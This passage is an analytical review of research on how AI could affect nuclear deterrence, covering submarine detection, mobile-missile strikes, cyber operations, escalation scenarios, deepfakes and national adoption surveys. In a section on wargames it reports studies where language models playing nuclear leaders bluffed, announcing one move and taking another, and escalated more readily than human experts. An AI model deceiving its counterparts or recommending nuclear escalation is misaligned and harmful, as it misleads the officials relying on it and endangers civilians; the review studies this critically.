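An attacker that locates three out of four boats still fails, because the fourth can retaliate. If only one boat is at sea, however, each improvement in the attacker's sensors directly raises its chance of success. Boats in port do little to help the defender, since Stefanick assumes that satellites can see them.

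The independence assumption is weak, because boats from the same fleet may sound alike, use the same strait or receive orders through the same network. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has intelligence revealing all four boats, and that otherwise it has a 30 per cent chance of locating each. The chance of finding all four is then about 10.7 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent if the detections were independent. For a state with several boats at sea, a leak or a broken code could therefore be more dangerous than an improvement in the attacker's sonar.

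China and Russia reduce their submarines' exposure by keeping them in bastions, waters close to home that their ships, aircraft and land-based defences can protect. The submarines avoid distant chokepoints this way, but staying close to home limits the reach of China's missiles. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that even China's newest submarine-launched missile cannot hit most of the United States from those waters.

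### The dispute over transparent oceans

Research published since the SIPRI project has mostly supported the sceptics. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most often said to expose submarines and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection. He judged that the improvement would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and that a threat to ballistic missile submarines was highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. His seminar paper, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, argues that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors would not address what currently limits detection, and that satellites and underwater laser detection would need technical advances he considers implausible.

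Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years and adds that the new technology may do more to protect submarines than to threaten them. A navy can install and maintain sensors, mines and autonomous vehicles more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. It could use them to detect attack submarines hunting its missile submarines, and could add decoys and jamming to confuse the search. Warming may also be making the ocean harder to search. Modelling in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) indicates that it is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas modelled.

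On the other side, Stupples, a professor at City St George's, University of London, who works on electronic warfare, argued in 2025 that AI was making the ocean transparent to machines and that submarines would no longer move unseen. According to Asia Times, he expects this by the mid-2030s and compares it to what radar did for the skies. *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*, Chen's 2025 article in the South China Morning Post, reported on a Chinese defence-industry study that claimed AI could leave only one submarine in 20 able to escape attack.

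The Chinese figure is weak evidence about missile submarines in the open ocean. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, cited by Asia Times, pointed out that such a result would require several layers of linked active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on the submarines' sound signatures. China could more plausibly build that network off its own coast, where it would threaten visiting attack submarines, than across the oceans where American missile submarines patrol. The German broadcaster DW suggested in *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) that the announcement might be psychological warfare.

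Stupples's forecast deserves more weight because it concerns the combined effect of many sensors, while Sanchez mostly assessed technologies one at a time. Weak signals from several sensors can add up to a detection, but only if the sensors are close enough to receive something, and nobody has publicly shown that a navy could keep enough of them in place across a whole ocean.

### What outsiders can judge

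Much of the relevant information is secret, including the range of military sonars, the noise of each submarine, patrol routes and the recordings a navy would use to train its software. Sanchez judges AI by what algorithms have done in unclassified research, and classified systems may do better. Secrecy matters less for physical limits, because sound weakens with distance and a sensor can cover only the water within its range, whether or not the system is classified. The estimate of vehicle numbers above would change if the detection range were 20 km instead of 5, but it would still show what a navy had to achieve.

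Analysts disagree about whether China's missile submarines could survive, which depends partly on how noisy they are, a figure that is not public. CSIS describes the Type 094 as "two magnitudes noisier" than American and Russian missile submarines and thinks it would probably not survive. If that means 100 times the sound power, under the simple spreading rule a listener could detect it from ten times as far away. Stefanick is less sure, citing a 2009 US Navy assessment that the class was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, but also Chinese claims that it was about as quiet as American Los Angeles-class attack submarines. A retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding the boats when a crisis began. In *China's deep difficulty* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute accepts that Chinese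 submarines seem to be improving but argues that the United States still dominates undersea warfare.

Public statements are poor evidence of whether submarines can be detected, because a navy that could find its rival's submarines would want to keep that secret, and one that could not might gain by pretending it could. Government spending is better evidence. The United States, which has more of its warheads on submarines than either China or Russia, has made a new class of missile submarine its navy's top priority since 2013. Russia and China are also building missile submarines. This suggests that all three governments expect these submarines to remain hard to find, and they presumably know more about the question than outside scholars. However, such programmes take decades, and officials rarely abandon them quickly.

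### Conventional strikes and mobile missiles

A state could also attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Its leaders might be more willing to order this than a nuclear first strike, because they could hope the victim would not respond with nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues described several ways AI might make such attacks more effective. Machine learning could guide missiles more precisely past air and missile defences, with less need for a radio link that the enemy could jam. Stealthy unmanned combat aircraft could enter defended airspace without risking a crew. AI could also help control hypersonic vehicles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

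These weapons are useful only if the attacker knows where to aim. Missile silos do not move, and satellites can see them. Many states therefore also put missiles on trucks, which can leave their garrisons in a crisis and hide. To find these missiles, the attacker has to sort through large quantities of satellite and drone imagery and other intelligence. Machine learning does this kind of work well.

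Faster image analysis matters because a mobile launcher can move after it is seen. If a launcher moves at up to 40 km an hour, analysts need an hour to recognize it in an image, and a weapon takes ten minutes to arrive, the launcher could by then be anywhere within about 47 km, an area of roughly 6,800 square kilometres. If software cut the analysis to five minutes, the radius would fall to 10 km and the area to about 310 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both areas. Faster analysis doesn't help if no sensor saw the launcher or if it has already driven into a tunnel.

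For years the standard example of how hard it is to find mobile missiles was the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots struggled to locate Iraq's Scuds. CSIS considers Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran, Operation Rising Lion, a closer guide to an attack on nuclear forces, because the stakes were higher and Israel had spent years gathering intelligence. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran fired about 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in the next ones. But by Israel's own figures two-thirds of the launchers survived, which would be a failure if each had carried a nuclear missile. CSIS credits intelligence penetration, smuggled drones and precision strikes, and does not mention AI. Software may have helped, but the CSIS account doesn't show how much.

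CSIS also modelled an American strike on China's land-based missiles in the 2030s. If Chinese mobile launchers were already on high alert, at most 22 survived in the model, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Far fewer survived in peacetime. No more than two or three silo-based missiles survived. These estimates mainly concern strikes with American nuclear warheads, and CSIS notes that conventional cruise missiles cannot reach silos deep inside China. The estimates also depend on detection probabilities adapted from a 2020 study by Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, so any error in those probabilities would affect the number of survivors. CSIS warned that trying to exploit the advantage would be dangerous, partly because the United States would have to hold back about half its deployed arsenal to deter Russia. It attributed China's vulnerability mainly to the forces China had chosen to build,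 and did not conclude that every nuclear force was vulnerable.

### Cyber operations before launch

An attacker might also try to stop missiles from launching by interfering with the computers and communications that control them. American officials call such measures "left of launch", because they come before the launch on a timeline. In 2016 one official told Congress that these measures would reduce the burden on missile defences. Boulanin and colleagues thought machine learning could help both attackers and defenders, since it can find unknown weaknesses in software and detect malicious programs and suspicious network activity. Better electronic jamming might also help an attacker interfere with a launch.

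The age of nuclear command systems has given them some accidental protection. In 2016 the US armed forces still used 8-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations, and they reportedly replaced them only in 2019. Modern digital systems are easier to maintain but may give an intruder more to attack. A cyber threat is also harder to assess than a missile. A state that finds an intruder in its command network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable the network, and even after finding nothing it cannot be sure that no intruder is there.

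### Entanglement and the attack on Russia's bombers

All these threats are worse where nuclear and conventional forces overlap, which specialists call entanglement. For example, the same network may carry orders to both, or the same base may house both kinds of missile. An attack meant to win a conventional war can then unintentionally damage the victim's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues cite James Acton, who argued in 2018 that vulnerable command-and-control systems increase the risk of a conventional war turning nuclear through misinterpretation. They thought AI would worsen the problem by making conventional weapons better able to reach nuclear targets.

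In a war over the western Pacific, the United States would want to sink Chinese attack submarines, but some of them would be guarding or operating near missile submarines. Chinese commanders might not know which kind the Americans were hunting. Stefanick cites a study by David Logan that suggests the United States might have to limit its anti-submarine operations to lower the risk of nuclear use, and so give up some conventional advantage.

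A real case came in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service launched small drones hidden in cargo trucks at air bases inside Russia. It had spent 18 months preparing the attack, called Operation Spiderweb. The Atlantic Council's *In defense of the US maintaining a balanced nuclear triad* puts the number of strategic bombers damaged or destroyed at more than 40. CSIS counts 40 aircraft hit, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, but does not say that all were strategic bombers. It also cites experts who estimated that Ukraine might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational bombers, because so many others were already out of service.

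The attack shows that cheap conventional weapons can seriously damage part of a major nuclear power's forces. It provides little evidence about whether AI can find hidden forces, since bombers parked at known bases are among the easiest nuclear targets to locate. The Atlantic Council points out that the United States has the same weakness because it keeps its B-2 and B-52 bombers on open ramps or in unhardened hangars.

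The bombers were also entangled, since Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. This gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to destroy them. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a conventional attack on nuclear-capable forces does not automatically lead to nuclear use. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so its ability to retaliate was never in doubt. A state that depended on a few dozen launchers could see a similar attack as a threat to its ability to retaliate.

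## Workshop scenarios: how states might react and how a crisis could reach nuclear use

At the project's workshops, experts discussed how governments might react if they believed a rival's AI would expose their nuclear forces and lost confidence in their ability to retaliate. They also discussed how a crisis might then lead to nuclear use. Boulanin and colleagues summarized these discussions in chapter 4 of the synthesis report. They attributed most views to unnamed people, such as "one Russian expert", and reported no vote counts. Readers can tell which ideas met objections, but not how many participants held them.

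### Why belief matters before anything is deployed

Boulanin and colleagues expected the latest advances in AI to take many years, perhaps decades, to become working military systems. But they thought the advances could unsettle nuclear powers much sooner, because deterrence depends on what each government believes about the other's forces. Jean-Marc Rickli, who studies emerging technology and security, wrote in volume I that misperceiving an adversary's AI is "destabilizing in itself".

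States are likely to misjudge each other's military AI because it is software, and one program can improve many weapons without changing how they look. A drone that flies itself may look the same as one that a crew flies by remote control. Even if a government let inspectors examine its software, it could install a new version after they left.

Governments also have reasons to exaggerate their capabilities. In March 2018 Putin told the Russian parliament that nothing could withstand Russia's new underwater drones. Rickli cited the speech as the kind of rhetoric that feeds misperception. Planners who hear such a claim tend to prepare for the worst, because underestimating the threat could leave them unable to retaliate, while overestimating it seems only to waste money. The rival then notices these preparations and may feel threatened. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

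A state that uses AI to improve its missile defences may see them purely as protection, while its rival fears they would let the state strike first and block the retaliation. Boulanin and colleagues linked Russian and Chinese work on underwater and hypersonic vehicles to American missile defences and to an American programme for fast, long-range conventional strikes. They also thought a state might turn to low-yield nuclear weapons if its conventional attacks could no longer get through.

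AI could also have a calming effect by making a government more confident in its own forces. It might help engineers predict faults in weapons or keep intruders out of command networks. If the weaker of two rivals gained more from AI, their relationship could become more stable.

### Five possible reactions

Boulanin and colleagues listed five things an insecure nuclear power might do: join a race for military AI, expand or modernize its nuclear arsenal, change its nuclear doctrine, put its weapons on higher alert, or automate their launch. They expected the choice to depend on the state's technology, money and politics.

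The project found signs that an AI race had already begun. China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had all published documents showing that they meant to compete in AI, though none clearly connected AI to nuclear deterrence. The main danger is that a state afraid of falling behind may rush and accept lower safety standards. In a nuclear force, even an error in a supporting system can be serious. Workshop participants generally agreed that governments should learn the technology's limits before relying on it in nuclear forces, though this is hard for a government that thinks its rival won't wait.

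States that cannot keep up with rivals' military technology might invest in nuclear weapons instead. Russians discussed this openly after 2014, when the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. In the 1950s the United States had relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces, and some analysts expected Russia to rely on them to make up for American conventional strength. Boulanin and colleagues thought India, Pakistan and North Korea might also be tempted. China's recent nuclear build-up gives the idea some support. Chernavskikh and Palayer think one cause is probably China's concern about American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous. Outsiders cannot tell how much this concern contributed relative to other motives.

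China and India both have no-first-use policies, pledges not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. Several workshop experts thought American advances could lead countries with such policies to adopt more offensive postures or even consider a first strike. One participant in the East Asian workshop said these advances had so far had little effect on China's pledge. The participant added that other countries would have to respond if machine learning made their forces less likely to survive an attack, and that alliances might then turn into technological blocs.

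China still has its pledge, but Russia revised its doctrine in 2024. Chernavskikh and Palayer report that the new version puts more emphasis on attacks from the air and space as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly mentions uncrewed aircraft. They attribute this to Russia's concern about drone incursions during the war in Ukraine. Ukraine had used drones with AI against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia was therefore reacting at least partly to weapons that had already hit it, whereas workshop participants had worried about how states would react to fear of future weapons.

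Raising alert levels would give leaders on both sides less time to decide in a crisis. In 2020, according to Boulanin and colleagues, only Russia and the United States had weapons they could launch within minutes, while China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom could have theirs ready within a day. Workshop participants doubted that insecurity about AI alone would lead a state to raise its alert level, but thought it might if relations between nuclear powers were already deteriorating badly.

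In volume I, Horowitz warned that conventional attacks at machine speed could push a state that doubts its second-strike capability towards launch on warning or giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. He stressed that the cause would be speed rather than autonomy, so hypersonic missiles could have the same effect.

Participants thought it unlikely that any major nuclear power would fully automate its launch decisions, and they noted general agreement among nuclear-armed states that doing so would be morally wrong. But no treaty forbids it. Boulanin and colleagues could imagine North Korea threatening full automation to deter an attack on its leaders. In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law under which its forces would strike automatically and immediately if an attack endangered their command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine would give the order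 or officers would act on instructions issued in advance. By June 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said explicitly that they would keep decisions on nuclear use under human control, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer.

### How a lost drone could lead to a nuclear alert

The workshops identified three ways AI could help push a crisis or conventional war to the nuclear level: accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. In accidental escalation, an unplanned event, such as a malfunction, takes the conflict past a threshold. A new Petrov incident would be an example. Rickli thought wrong information from an algorithm was much more likely to cause such an accident than a machine that launched weapons by itself. To illustrate how strangely autonomous software can fail, he cited a 2016 hacking contest between computer programs, organized by an American military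 research agency. One program stopped halfway through, and another repaired some damage but crippled the machine it was supposed to protect.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts intentionally but does not realize that its opponent will see the act as crossing a threshold. Participants discussed how a drone could cause this if an opponent mistook a surveillance drone for an armed one, or suspected that a conventionally armed drone carried a nuclear weapon. Participants did not think either mistake alone would cause nuclear use, at least in the near term.

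Participants considered the danger lower in Asia. India and Pakistan had made little use of armed drones by then, and they thought China's and India's no-first-use pledges would encourage restraint. One Chinese expert was more worried about cyberattacks. Participants found the scenario more plausible between Russia and the United States, because both kept nuclear weapons on alert and were developing drones that might carry them. They worried most about underwater vehicles, which are hard to detect and identify.

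One participant imagined the following sequence near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base:

1. An American ally loses control of an underwater surveillance drone that was supposed to stay near Russian waters but outside them. It does not tell the United States.
2. Russian underwater sensors detect an unknown object, which could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo.
3. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert.
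4. American surveillance detects the Russian alert, and the United States raises its own.

Neither nuclear power intends to threaten the other, and the United States does not know what Russia is reacting to. Boulanin and colleagues called the scenario a remote possibility but thought it showed how a state without nuclear weapons could cause a crisis between two that have them. They saw the same problem in East Asia, where the United States has promised to protect allies such as Japan and South Korea. At a 2015 dialogue, a Chinese military expert said that if Japan intercepted a Chinese ballistic missile on behalf of the United States, China would regard it as an act of war.

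A scenario like this can show where someone could stop the escalation, and here a phone call from the ally would probably be enough. It doesn't show how likely the escalation is, and each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lost drone has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the Russian sensors, Russia then has a 10 per cent chance of raising its alert, and the United States has a 50 per cent chance of following. One lost drone in 200 would lead to a double alert. If navies lost one drone every ten years, that would happen about once in 2,000 years, but if they lost ten a year, it would happen about once in 20. The scenario also ends with both sides on alert, so it does not explain how either would come to use a nuclear weapon.

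In a real case that did not escalate, China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it about a week later, without much damage to relations. A US workshop participant thought uncrewed systems would lead to more "grey zone" conflict, meaning military action without a declaration of war, but would not increase the risk of escalation. Boulanin and colleagues agreed that seizing a crewed submarine would have been far more serious. The Murmansk scenario differs from the 2016 case because Russia does not know what it has found or who sent it. In 2016 both governments knew whose drone it was, and it was unarmed.

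Less dangerous incidents can increase the overall risk if they happen much more often. Justin Bronk, who wrote about uncrewed combat aircraft in volume I, asked whether shooting one down would be slightly less escalatory than shooting down a crewed aircraft, but more likely. If an incident with an uncrewed aircraft were a tenth as likely to cause a serious crisis, but there were 20 times as many incidents, the number of crises would double.

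### Faked evidence and hidden intruders

Workshop participants also considered a third party trying to provoke a conflict between nuclear powers. Boulanin and colleagues took one example from the analyst Mark Fitzpatrick. In it, someone circulates deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI, which appear to show that chemical or biological weapons have killed American soldiers in Syria. People argue over whether the United States should retaliate with nuclear weapons. Another deepfake then appears to show that the United States has put its nuclear forces on high alert, and other countries raise their own alert levels.

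The authors thought intelligence agencies would eventually expose such fakes, so the fakes alone probably wouldn't lead to nuclear use, though they could quickly cause a lot of tension. Exposure may come too late if leaders have only minutes to decide. Indian and Pakistani participants worried that some states would be less prepared than others, since a crisis could start if just one state believed a fake.

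Boulanin and colleagues also thought an attacker would need unusual resources, because making a believable fake took technical expertise and data, and spreading it effectively took skills that were hard to acquire. But Frank Sauer, a political scientist who contributed to volume I, had already written that making deepfakes was "well within the range" of various non-state actors.

Sauer's view has held up better. By 2025 commercial services could generate video with matching speech from text, so making a convincing clip no longer required much expertise. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. AI-generated clips of destroyed Israeli buildings and downed aircraft spread widely during the war between Israel and Iran the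 following month. Makers of such videos may not need a sophisticated campaign to distribute them, because journalists and ordinary users will share them.

An attacker may not need video. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fabricated news article in which an Israeli politician threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry publicly denied the threat, and the matter went no further.

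None of these fakes is known to have affected a decision about nuclear weapons. They circulated in public, so the governments concerned could easily contradict them. A forgery passed privately to an intelligence agency might take longer to expose. A convincing voice would not be enough to forge a launch order where crews also require authentication codes. Fakes might do more harm to informal contacts, such as a call between officials trying to end a crisis. People who know that fakes are common may also dismiss a genuine recording or reassurance.

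Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, in their essay for volume I, were more concerned with slower attacks on the systems and people that support nuclear forces. In one of their two scenarios, country A uses machine learning to search procurement and trade records for clues about country B's military hardware and software. It then obtains the code, or a copy of the system, and uses automated tools to look for flaws. Finally, it launches the attack from poorly protected computers it has taken over in other countries, disguising its traffic so that B's defences do not detect it. The general-purpose models that now write software could speed up much of this work.

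In the other scenario, A tries to weaken B's nuclear forces by influencing opinion. It identifies politicians who vote on nuclear budgets, officers who plan for escalation, and young people who might join the nuclear forces. It studies what they read and believe, tests messages on them, and keeps the ones that work. A cautious community might see stories about nuclear accidents, while people who want lower public spending might see how much the weapons cost. Forged videos could reinforce what people already tend to believe. A's aim is to reduce B's readiness or make B less likely to use nuclear weapons in response to an ambiguous threat.

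Avin and Amadae acknowledged that both kinds of attack date from the cold war and argued that machine learning mainly makes them cheaper, faster and harder to trace. They also admitted that it is hard to describe how an attack on a supporting system would end in an unauthorized launch. Their more convincing argument is that entanglement makes cyberattacks easy to misjudge, because an intruder may not know that a satellite or logistics network also serves nuclear forces. A state that does not know whether intruders have damaged its systems could also be too confident and make reckless threats, or be too afraid and strike early. Avin and Amadae doubted the value of threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, because such threats create another way for a false alarm, or a mistake about who was responsible, to start a nuclear war.

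### Choosing to use nuclear weapons

Boulanin and colleagues described two versions of deliberate escalation, in which a state knowingly crosses the nuclear threshold. In one, software finds signs that an enemy is planning a surprise attack, and the state strikes first. In the other, a state that is losing a conventional war, partly because its enemy has better AI, uses nuclear weapons to make up for its weakness.

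A simple calculation shows when a state might be tempted to strike first. Let *S* be the damage it expects if the enemy attacks first, *F* the damage it expects from retaliation if it attacks first, and *p* the chance that the enemy is about to attack. If the state loses nothing by waiting when no attack comes, striking first reduces its expected damage only when *p* exceeds *F*/*S*. If the enemy could retaliate just as strongly after being hit, *F* equals *S*, and striking first never reduces expected damage, even if an attack is certain. With invented values of 100 for *S* and 40 for *F*, the threshold is 40 per cent. If AI helps the state find more of the enemy's missiles and *F* falls to 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

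AI could therefore encourage a first strike by lowering the threshold or by raising the estimate of *p*. Workshop participants focused on the estimate and found many problems with it. A Russian expert pointed out that software that predicts attacks, like early-warning software, would have no real examples to train on. Its engineers' national assumptions about the enemy could also affect how heavily it weighted each warning sign. Participants doubted that a government would strike based on the software's prediction alone. They expected leaders to look for confirmation from other sources, such as spies, and possibly to wait until sensors detected a launch.

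Chernavskikh and Palayer describe one way those checks could weaken. Armed forces now use AI to organize information, predict events and recommend actions, and even a system that only presents information can affect what leaders conclude. If AI has already processed most of the intelligence a leader sees, a second report may not independently confirm the first. They also argue that AI is much better at tasks such as predicting where a missile will land than at working out what an opponent intends. They expect the danger to depend on how a strike is authorized. A president who can order a strike alone, as in France, Russia and the United States, has fewer people to question a mistaken assessment than a leader who needs the agreement of a group, as may be the case in China.

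Several participants found the second version more credible. They could imagine North Korea relying on nuclear weapons because it lacked the resources to use AI fully or fight an effective conventional war. Boulanin and colleagues thought AI would play only a secondary role in such a decision. It would be one of several causes of the conventional imbalance, and the states would already have to be in a deep crisis or at war.

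They were similarly cautious about the scenarios as a whole. In the conditions of 2020, they found it hard to imagine that AI alone would be the decisive trigger for nuclear use, and thought that political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. This claim is modest, because wars rarely have a single cause, and it depends on political conditions, which have since worsened. Chernavskikh and Palayer wrote in 2025 that nuclear-armed states and their allies were relying more on nuclear deterrence as international security deteriorated. If AI is dangerous mainly when relations are already bad, the 2020 reasoning implies that the risk is higher now, even if the technology had not changed. Chernavskikh and Palayer leave open whether AI creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes how escalation works.

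### Simulated crises played by language models

Boulanin and colleagues listed better wargames among the possible benefits of AI. They cited SIGNAL, an online game from the University of California, Berkeley, that records how people behave in an escalating conflict. Researchers have since run crisis games with language models instead of people as the players.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out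 nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

No model chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Payne concluded that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not hold the models back, although strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

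Time limits appeared to make a large difference. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline. If those six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of it losing all four open-ended games would be only about 3 per cent. But three of those four games were against Claude Sonnet 4, which won every open-ended game it played against another model. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the change.

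Some of Payne's other conclusions also depend on the game's design. He describes the models' deception as spontaneous, but players had to make a public announcement and choose a separate private action on every turn, which made bluffing an obvious option. The instructions gave one side a leader with a high tolerance for risk. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout, so the setting may have rewarded pressing on. Payne says such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

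Earlier studies help little with that comparison. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite this as evidence that models chose more escalatory options than human participants, but the study had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with national security experts, in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were "significantly more aggressive". *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes a weaker sentence, in which the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changes to the scenario affect them significantly.

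These games reveal little about human leaders. A model has no life, family or country to lose, and repeated games with three models do not represent a range of decision-makers. The explanations a model writes may also not be the real causes of its choices. The results are more relevant to the advice a model might give an official, especially as Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that the wording of a system's output could influence leaders' choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that Payne ran all his games in English and asks whether the cultural associations of another language could make a model more restrained. If so, two officials describing the same crisis in different languages might receive different advice.

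## Policy documents and expert essays: the Euro-Atlantic

Most of the dangers discussed at the workshops depend on governments putting AI into their nuclear forces, or into conventional forces that could threaten another state's nuclear forces. In chapter 3 of the synthesis report, Boulanin and colleagues surveyed eight nuclear-armed states to find out how far they had gone. Four of them, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France, are also the subject of most of volume I. Their official documents contained very little about AI in nuclear forces. The essayists expected more use of AI there, and their accounts of Russia are hard to reconcile with what officials had said.

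### How the survey worked

For each state, the survey examined policy, including whether AI was on the government's agenda and what it wanted military AI to do. It also examined adoption, including how well placed the state was to use recent advances and what its armed forces had already taken up. Boulanin and colleagues sorted the military uses into early warning and intelligence, command and control, precision strike and delivery, and other operations such as cyberwarfare and guarding weapons. They used public sources, mainly government strategies, speeches, statements at international meetings, manufacturers' web pages and press reports.

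They warned about the limits of this material. Governments keep technical details secret, and they may exaggerate or play down what they do publish. AI is also used in many different systems, so a country can be advanced at one task and behind at another. A single grade for each country would therefore mean little.

Official statements about military AI can be hard to interpret. In August 2018 the commander of Russia's long-range aviation, Lieutenant General Sergei Kobylash, presented a modernized Tu-22M3M bomber and said it "has artificial intelligence". Boulanin and colleagues could not establish whether it did, or what the software was for. Omissions are just as hard to interpret. The Department of Defense's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, did not discuss AI, and its only reference to autonomous systems concerned a Russian one. The department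 may have had no plans to use AI in its nuclear forces, secret plans, or plans too minor to mention.

### Why "capability race"

Journalists and officials often call the competition over AI an arms race. Lewis Fry Richardson coined that term for the build-ups before the two world wars, and during the cold war it meant competing over the number of weapons or their range, speed and power. Boulanin and colleagues thought it fitted AI badly and preferred "capability race". They saw AI as more like electricity than a weapon such as a missile. Civilian companies led its development, mostly for consumers, and outside China no government controlled them. States were competing mainly for skilled people, data and computing power, not yet for large stocks of AI weapons.

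They also worried that describing AI as an arms race could help create one. Officials who hear the phrase may treat AI primarily as a security problem, give it a larger military role and divide research along national lines.

The argument about what states compete for is convincing, since a count of weapons would miss most of the competition. The worry about wording applies almost equally to the paper's own term, because an official who believes a rival is ahead in a capability race has the same reason to hurry. Much of the evidence for a race also consisted of declared ambitions. In September 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2018 the British government wanted the country to be "the best in the world". Such statements show that governments felt they were competing, but not how much of their spending the rivalry caused.

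### What the four governments planned

The United States published more than the others, and Boulanin and colleagues judged its armed forces the most advanced in adopting AI. The Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 failed to deliver the automated battlefield that planners expected, and official interest recovered only in the 2010s. In 2018 the military research agency DARPA announced $2 billion for new AI work.

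The AI in American service was fairly modest. It included guided munitions and air defences that recognized targets, voice-controlled aids for pilots, and uncrewed vehicles that followed a list of coordinates. All of these relied on hand-written rules, and the recognition software could identify only large types of military object that engineers had defined in advance. Newer systems such as Perdix, a swarm of more than 100 small drones, had performed well in demonstrations. But of the new systems the survey highlighted, only the MQ-25 Stingray drone and the Orca underwater vehicle had become procurement programmes. The armed forces were still exploring the technology and had yet to solve problems of safety, reliability and acceptance by their own personnel.

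They also depended on companies that did not need their business. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone video.

The United States expected to spend $494 billion on modernizing and operating its nuclear arsenal between 2019 and 2028. Nobody outside government could say how much of the programme involved AI. In volume I, Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear danger, suggested three likely uses: helping early-warning radars tell missiles from aircraft or birds, guiding cruise missiles close to the ground, and detecting malicious software. He could cite only weak evidence, such as a study of machine learning in radar ornithology, the tracking of birds by radar, to support the first use.

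Stoutland was more concerned about how engineers adopt a useful technology. The people who first networked computers did not foresee the security problems, and critical systems now run on software that nobody can guarantee is secure. He feared that the performance gains from machine learning would be as hard to resist as the benefits of networking had been. He also asked whether officials would be comfortable acting on a warning from software whose reasoning nobody could describe simply.

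Russia's public plans were more general. The defence ministry's ten-point plan of March 2018 proposed a laboratory, training, war games and an annual conference, but did not explain which military missions AI would serve. The national strategy of October 2019 was entirely civilian. In 2017 Herman Gref, who ran the bank Sberbank, counted only 6,000 to 6,500 AI researchers in the country, which also depended on foreign chips. Boulanin and colleagues thought Russia would struggle to compete with China or the United States.

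The Russian armed forces expected machine learning to help first with satellite images and early-warning data. The project's inference that machine learning was still separate from nuclear command and delivery is weak. It rests mainly on a list of expected uses from Era, a military research park, and a government would be unlikely to advertise the most sensitive uses there.

The British Ministry of Defence had considered in more detail how people and machines should work together. In *Human–Machine Teaming* (2018), its doctrine centre argued that military advantage would come from combining them well. It also named three obstacles: shortages of data, of engineers with security clearance, and of components secure enough for military use. The ministry had published nothing about AI in nuclear forces. Boulanin and colleagues inferred that it would avoid automating nuclear decisions, and that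 American choices would influence British ones because Britain's Trident nuclear programme relies heavily on the United States.

France was the most openly cautious. Its armed forces minister, Florence Parly, promised €100 million a year for military AI from 2019 to 2025, but also called the technology too immature for critical systems. A ministry task force warned in September 2019 that progress in military AI could make adversaries insecure and encourage them to escalate in a crisis, which is close to the SIPRI project's argument. President Emmanuel Macron said that "the go or no-go decision should be a human decision". However, France defined the autonomous weapons it rejected as only mobile systems that choose and fire on targets without any human intervention or approval, which left room for a great deal of autonomy.

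### What the adoption tables show

For each state, Boulanin and colleagues compiled a table of AI in its "nuclear deterrence architecture", with examples and their status. The totals below are counts of the entries in those tables.

| State | Entries | Deployed | In production | In research and development | No example found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Russia | 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
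| United Kingdom | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| France | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

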